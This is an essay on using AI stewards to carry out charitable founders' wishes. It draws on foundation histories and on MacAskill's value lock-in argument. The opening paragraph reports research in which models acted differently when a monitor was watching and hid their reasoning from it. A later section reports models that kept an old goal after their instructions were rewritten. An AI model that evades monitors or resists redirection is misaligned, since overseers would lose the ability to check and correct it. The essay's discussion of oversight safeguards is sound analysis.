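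Watching the steward at work avoids the problem of invented cases, but this is also getting harder. Overseers commonly use one AI to review another's actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties this relies on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news outlet ifeng, models in the tests sometimes behaved differently depending on whether a monitor was watching. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, problems that take a strong maths student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A steward with this ability could weigh a grant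 in ways that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

Grant-making is easier to check than most of what AI agents do. A steward makes perhaps a few hundred decisions a year, each with a named recipient and a sum of money. If its founder left terms as specific as J. Howard Pew's, anyone could check the published grants against them without knowing the steward's reasoning. This check doesn't work for a steward that predicts what its founder would have said, because its answers can only be compared with other predictions.

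A foundation that rented its steward would also depend on the developer for evidence about the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's safety claims for the independent evaluator METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a small-town foundation would be unlikely to get better terms.

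### Who could change the steward

Even if the Ashby founder had dealt with all this and her steward did exactly what its system message told it to do, somebody could still edit the message. In another of their tests, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system message halfway through, replacing the goal of profit with one of low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models took up the new goal at once. If a steward is faithful only in the sense that it obeys its current instructions, it will obey whoever changes them. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, but that is no safer, because a steward that nobody could redirect would also ignore a court order like the 1968 ruling that opened Girard College to Black pupils.

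The mayor who wanted Ashby's fund for a stadium would once have needed five of the nine trustees on his side, and waiting for five vacancies could take ten years. With an AI steward in charge, he needs the cooperation of whoever holds the password. Roderick MacArthur's fight for his father's foundation took two years and went through the courts, but somebody could change a system message in a minute without telling anyone. If a company manages the steward, as in Murphy and Hirsch's proposal, the mayor would need to bribe, persuade or replace its manager.

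If five thousand foundations rented the same model, its developer could shift all of them in the same direction with one round of retraining, even unintentionally. Five thousand human boards would hardly ever drift in the same direction at the same time.

A founder can make secret changes harder by publishing a digital fingerprint of the steward, a short code computed from the model's file and its instructions. The code will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. The attorney general and a rival charity could hold copies of the file and instructions, and check from time to time that the steward in use is the one the founder approved. The foundation would have to hold the model itself, because a company that rents out a model keeps the file. The founder could also require five of seven people to sign any change, and a court order before anyone changed the deed. These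 would be strong protections against a lone mayor.

But the seven signatories will die too, and somebody has to choose their successors. The signatories would decide when the old model had become too outdated to use, which model should replace it, and what the steward should learn about the years since the founder's death. If they also chose their own successors, they would in effect be a self-perpetuating board. The law might also treat them as technicians and not hold them to a trustee's duties. The founder would do better to make them trustees, so that the attorney general could at least take them to court.

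## Whether perfect fidelity would be an improvement

Suppose the seven signatories do their job, nobody tampers with the file, and the Ashby founder's steward applies her wishes as exactly in 2126 as in 2026. The donor-intent movement would call that a success. Turgot would probably have compared it to a leper hospital that could never close. Each view depends on premises about what human trustees get wrong and how people correct those mistakes, and some of those premises are better supported than others.

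### What a faithful steward would improve

The simplest argument for an AI steward is that it would keep promises that people break. Beryl Buck's lawyer, John Elliott Cook, said the San Francisco Foundation's director had repeatedly assured him, in person and in writing, that the foundation would be loyal to her wishes. According to Dale, Cook never knew that the foundation's governing documents contained a "variance power", which let its distribution committee change the purpose of a gift without going to court. By June 1979, before it had accepted the Buck money, the foundation was exploring how to escape the requirement to spend it in Marin County, but it kept publicly proclaiming its commitment to her will for years.

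A steward that acted only on Buck's will would have had no such plans to hide, which is an improvement. But a dead founder can't release anyone from a promise when circumstances change, as a living person can. A steward that imitated her could say "I release you", but this would be a prediction that she would have agreed, which is weaker than her agreement.

A steward would also have no use for a salary, let alone one as large as the Bishop Trust's trustees paid themselves. The people around it could still profit, though, and the law may not stop them. Erskine reports that Tennessee no longer lists good faith among the duties that a trust's terms can't waive, and that Delaware lets a founder excuse trustees from liability for everything short of "willful misconduct". Theft also had little to do with the changes at Ford or Carnegie, where critics complain about the trustees' politics. A steward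 that could only read the accounts, with no control over grants, would catch most self-dealing anyway.

The argument about means and ends is more ambitious. A steward that knew the founder's purpose could drop a failing method at once, without the loyalty that trustees feel towards charities they have supported for years. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* gives the hypothetical example of a donor who pays for research into a cure for Zika, a virus that mosquitoes spread. Until scientists found a cure, a steward could keep moving the money to the most promising laboratory. Afterwards, it would need to know whether the donor had cared about Zika, mosquito-borne viruses or epidemics in general, and even a clever steward would struggle to work that out if the donor had never said.

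Bill Daniels came closer than most founders to stating his intentions, enclosing a note with each cheque to explain what he hoped the money would do. After he died in 2000, the Daniels Fund's directors still needed five years to bring the fund back to his intentions, partly by reading his letters. Philanthropy Roundtable blames this partly on his failure to spell out the values behind his giving. An AI could have sorted his papers in a day and matched each grant to a note, but it would still have had to infer those values.

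Finally, a steward might give courts better evidence of what a founder wanted. Murphy imagines being able to "call up" Beryl Buck, and a judge who has to guess anyway might welcome even an imperfect prediction. But the judge in her case had five wills that all named Marin, which were better evidence than any model's prediction. A prediction would matter more when a founder had left little evidence of their wishes, but the model would then have little to learn from.

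An AI steward's records could be more useful than its predictions. Brown notes that English trustees don't have to disclose their reasons for a decision, a rule the 1964 case *Re Londonderry's Settlement* confirmed. A judge may therefore learn very little about why the trustees changed course. A steward could log every fact it received and every grant it refused, and a judge could use this log without trusting the steward's explanations.

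### How fidelity could preserve a mistake

The philosopher William MacAskill, known for arguing that people should give much more weight to future generations, has written most about the opposite danger, which he calls value lock-in. His objection applies even if the values are good. As Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, later generations will probably have more insight than we do, just as we have more than earlier ones. So MacAskill wants to keep society like molten glass, which people can still reshape.

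In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes death as "a natural brake" on the persistence of any set of values. He cites Max Planck's view that science advances one funeral at a time, and suggests that moral progress may too. AI could remove that brake. His main example applies Murphy's idea for Beryl Buck to a whole country. A government has an AI enforce its constitution and keeps a copy of the original AI. It reloads that copy to check that the AIs doing the work still hold to their first goals as they learn, as if a court could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them.

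An AI steward would mostly prevent the usual ways a foundation departs from its founder's intent. In January 1984 the San Francisco Foundation's committee voted four to two, with one abstention, to use the variance power for the Buck money. Seven copies of one steward would have voted unanimously in 1984 and the same way every year after.

Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, draws lessons for perpetual trusts from the fee tail, an older form of permanent control that kept English land in one line of descendants. By the late fifteenth century, owners were escaping it through the "common recovery", a sham lawsuit in which the owner deliberately lost the land to an accomplice, who then returned it free of the restriction. Judges knew the lawsuits were shams and allowed them. This escape required an owner willing to deceptively defeat a dead person's wishes, which a faithful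 steward would never do.

Courts could still change a founder's terms, but someone has to petition them, usually the trustee. If the steward controls the trustee and sees no reason to petition, only an overworked attorney general is left to do it. Some ways of departing from a founder's terms are not worth preserving, though, as Philadelphia's handling of Franklin's fund showed.

The next premise is that mistakes would last longer. MacAskill sets out the mathematics in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes this essay. If h(t) is the rate at which a state of affairs is likely to end at time t, the chance that it survives until time T is exp(−∫h(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to T. If h(t) falls fast enough, the integral stays below a fixed limit however large T gets, and there is some chance that the state never ends.

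Suppose people have a 2 percent chance each year of correcting a founder's mistake. After a century, about 13 percent of such mistakes would survive. If the chance instead started at 2 percent and steadily declined, halving every ten years, about 75 percent would never be corrected. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for something like this, where rulers who are secure for ten years use the time to become secure for the next twenty, and then for forty.

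A foundation would struggle to do that, because a legislature can change charity law at any time. The chance of correction would more likely fall for a while and then level off. But even if it held steady at half a percent a year, 61 percent of mistakes would survive a century.

The combined effect of many faithful foundations is harder to judge. Suppose founders endow $10 billion a year and every fund keeps its real value. After a century the funds would hold $1 trillion. With perfect stewards, half of that money would follow terms more than fifty years old. If human boards instead moved 2 percent of the money to newer aims each year, about 18 percent would. These rates are invented, and the effect would be smaller in a growing economy. If new endowments grew by 2 percent a year, about 27 percent of the money would follow terms that old under perfect stewards. Crawford's proposed cap on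 the wealth that purpose trusts can tie up would reduce the effect further.

Foundations that stayed perfectly faithful to their founders would still be a long way from locking in a society's values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that lock-in requires one power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere. Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close is "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up, and he doubts that it will happen. His objection works well against fears about charities, because thousands of founders with different aims are not one power, and governments and new donors can pay for what old foundations neglect. MacAskill himself notes that ideas can spread even if ownership is frozen. There is still a smaller worry that a lot of money would keep serving old priorities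 after most people had stopped sharing them.

Annino raises a problem that would remain even if the steward were always right. Succession has meant that one generation stops making decisions so that the next can learn to make them. Families already struggle with a dominant founder's shadow, and she writes that with an AI "founder shadow may become founder presence". After sixty years of approving the steward's recommendations, the Ashby trustees would be badly prepared to choose a new purpose when a court asked them to.

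### Four cases with a faithful steward

The table gives a best guess at what each design would have done. The founders' predicted answers are the most speculative.

| Case | Applies the written terms | Pursues the stated purpose | Predicts the founder's answer | Only watches the trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Approves any charitable grant | Picks the causes itself | Favours Detroit, if it follows Henry | Finds no breach |
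| Barnes | Stays in Merion until the money runs out | Asks early for better investments, and later accepts the move | Sells other property first | Reports what the trustees haven't tried |
| Buck | Gives only in Marin | Gives in Marin, to the needy first | Almost certainly Marin | Reports the private plans of 1979 |
| Girard | Excludes Black boys until a court stops it | Depends on how it reads "white" | Probably excludes them | Reports the first Black pupil as a breach |

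A steward would have had almost nothing to be faithful to at the Ford Foundation. It would have had to decide what the charter's "public welfare" required, and its judgement would have come largely from the company that trained it, so in practice Ford's money would have served that company's idea of welfare. A steward that imitated Henry might have kept paying for the hospital, or advised closing a foundation he never much liked. One that imitated Edsel, who signed the charter, might have preferred the arts.

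At the Barnes Foundation, a steward that applied the written terms would never have petitioned to move and would have kept the money in government bonds. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that Barnes bequeathed the foundation $10 million. American prices rose about fivefold between his death in 1951 and 1990, so the bequest needed to grow to roughly $50 million to keep its value, and bonds could not do that while their interest paid the bills. *Judge*, a radio report (Rose, 2004), put the art's value at $20 billion, but paragraph 10 forbade selling any of it. Eventually the trust would have failed, and paragraph 11 could have sent the pictures to the museum Barnes despised.

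A steward that pursued Barnes's stated purpose would have petitioned decades earlier for permission to buy shares. Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* reports that about $100 million of the donors' $150 million was for the move and only $50 million was for the endowment. Judge Ott thought in 2004 that the endowment needed roughly that $50 million, so buying shares earlier might have prevented the crisis. If the crisis had come anyway, this steward would probably have accepted the donors' offer, because teaching in Philadelphia would have served Barnes's purpose better than no longer teaching at all.

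It would have been as exposed to rich donors as the trustees were. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* reports that Ott called the backing of these donors, whom a witness described as "alpha donors", an important consideration. A lawyer quoted in the article feared that donors would learn to sway courts by offering or withholding money.

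A steward that accurately imitated Barnes might instead have soon broken paragraph 13, because Barnes went on making changes until he died. Pew describes him shouting for his handyman to come and rearrange a picture. Faced with the proposed move, the steward would probably have sold the country estate first and considered any offer that kept the gallery in Merion. An opponent of the move claims in Broad Street Review that Montgomery County later had proposals that would have made the gallery solvent there at no cost to taxpayers, but that Ott refused to hear them because the county lacked standing.

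A watching steward would have helped most in this case. No opponent in Ott's court had the power to question the trustees, and the steward could have listed the assets they hadn't tried to sell and the neighbours they hadn't asked. It would have needed to report to the judge as well as the attorney general, whose office had already taken the trustees' side.

Fidelity looks best in the Buck case. A steward that followed her purpose, which began with care for the needy in Marin, would probably have refused the grant for a swimming coach. It might have taken up an idea from a meeting the foundation held in April 1983, to use Marin as a laboratory for social services that other places could copy. This would have helped poor people elsewhere without spending her money outside Marin. A steward that imitated Buck should have kept the money in Marin, as her five wills did. If it hadn't, I would suspect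 the question it was asked, because asking her to share an unexpected fortune with poorer neighbours invites a yes.

In November 1979, a month before the court's first order setting up the trust, a watching steward could have told the court that the foundation was already discussing spending the money elsewhere. The judge could then have chosen another trustee and perhaps avoided $12 million in legal fees. But under perfect fidelity, the four poorer counties, home to most of the Bay Area's people, would still have received no grants.

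Pennsylvania tried something close to a faithful steward at Girard College when private trustees replaced the city's board. One of them testified that they had sworn to manage Girard's will "in accordance with the way it was written", according to the Third Circuit's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown* (1968). They kept Black boys out until a federal court "permanently enjoined" them from doing so, in an order the National Archives reproduces. A steward that applied the written terms would still be excluding Black boys today if no court had stopped it.

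Pursuing Girard's purpose would not clearly have helped. He wrote that he wished to educate the poor, but also specified "poor male white orphan children", and a steward would have had to decide which phrase stated the purpose. The appeals judges thought that Girard, in a changed world, would have been "quietly happy" to see the school open to everyone, but they were imagining a Girard who shared their beliefs in 1968. A model trained on his papers up to 1831 would more likely have predicted that he wanted to keep the restriction he wrote.

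The judges also found it inconceivable that the city's trustees, if left in place, would have turned away any qualified child. This seems generous, since those trustees had fought the two applicants all the way to the Supreme Court. Human trustees can correct a founder, but here judges had to make them do it. A watching steward would have done little harm, because it would have reported any breach to the attorney general, who was among those suing to admit the boys.

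### What each remedy keeps

If the steward only watches or advises, people keep every way out they would have without it. Brown would limit the steward to this kind of operational role. Watching protects fidelity only where the terms are specific and somebody acts on the reports. Advice covers more questions but can quietly turn into control. Brown cites the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li's worry about a "superdirector" effect, in which a board's heavy reliance on an AI interferes with human deliberation. Trustees could reduce that risk by writing down their own decision and reasons before they see the steward's advice.

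A founder could instead bind the steward to a purpose and leave the means open. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes MacAskill's similar idea for whole societies. He takes the US Constitutional Convention as a model of locking in a process that allows experiment rather than a particular outcome. In a foundation, this approach would have saved Barnes's investments. It would not reliably have removed Girard's racial limit, because he wrote that limit into the description of the children he wanted to help. The approach also works only if the founder marks which terms are ends. Dale suggests, not quite seriously, that Buck's will could have added "I really mean it!" Without such a marking, trustees can describe almost any term as a means.

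Of these remedies, a court's power to override the steward is the only one a founder can't leave out. Magallanes describes cy près as the English courts' response to the point where fidelity to the dead hand "ceases to be rational". It preserves a great deal of fidelity, because the founder's terms stand until somebody proves a case against them. But correction is slow. It took fourteen years at Girard College, and a steward could prolong it by tirelessly using the endowment to fight every petition. The law could require a steward to stay neutral in such cases, hand over its records, and tell the attorney general when the founder's purpose seems to have failed.

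Letting living trustees amend the terms is much faster, and the voting rule determines how closely the foundation keeps to the founder's intent. Community foundations adopted variance powers, which let trustees change a gift's terms, because they feared being bound forever by donors' original wishes. Frederick Goff, a Cleveland lawyer, championed the idea early on. If the San Francisco Foundation had needed only a simple majority, the four votes in favor would have lifted Buck's limit in January 1984 without a judge. A two-thirds rule would have required five. A steward could stop trustees from changing the purpose quietly by publishing its assessment of every proposed amendment before the vote. Founders should also know that the power exists. In November 1986, three months after the Buck ruling, an association of community foundations advertised in *The New York Times* that gifts would always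 carry out their original purpose, but didn't mention variance powers.

An end date allows complete fidelity to the founders' intent for a set period, after which that intent no longer applies. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after an AI has done a certain amount of computing. He cites Jefferson's letter to Madison and Intelsat, the international satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later.

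The donor-intent movement tends to play down what is lost when a whole foundation closes. Fleishman fears that if donors give up on perpetual foundations, America will lose what Paul Ylvisaker of the Ford Foundation called its "passing gear", the money that helps new institutions get started. A founder could avoid this by ending only the steward's mandate. The foundation would keep its money, and every twenty years living people would decide whether to reappoint the steward, change its instructions or do without it.

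Someone might object that a steward which imitated the founder perfectly would be equivalent to the founder still being there, so no renewal would be needed. MacAskill considers a version of this objection and accepts that Jefferson's argument wouldn't apply to an immortal generation, but he suspects that over long enough periods we should treat a person's later self as somebody else. If that is right for a founder who lived for two centuries, a copy has an even weaker claim to continue without renewal.

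MacAskill also admits that people might spend huge sums competing for influence as a renewal date approaches. The mayor of Ashby would know the date twenty years ahead and could use that time to get his allies onto the board, so the founder would do better to leave the renewal to a judge.
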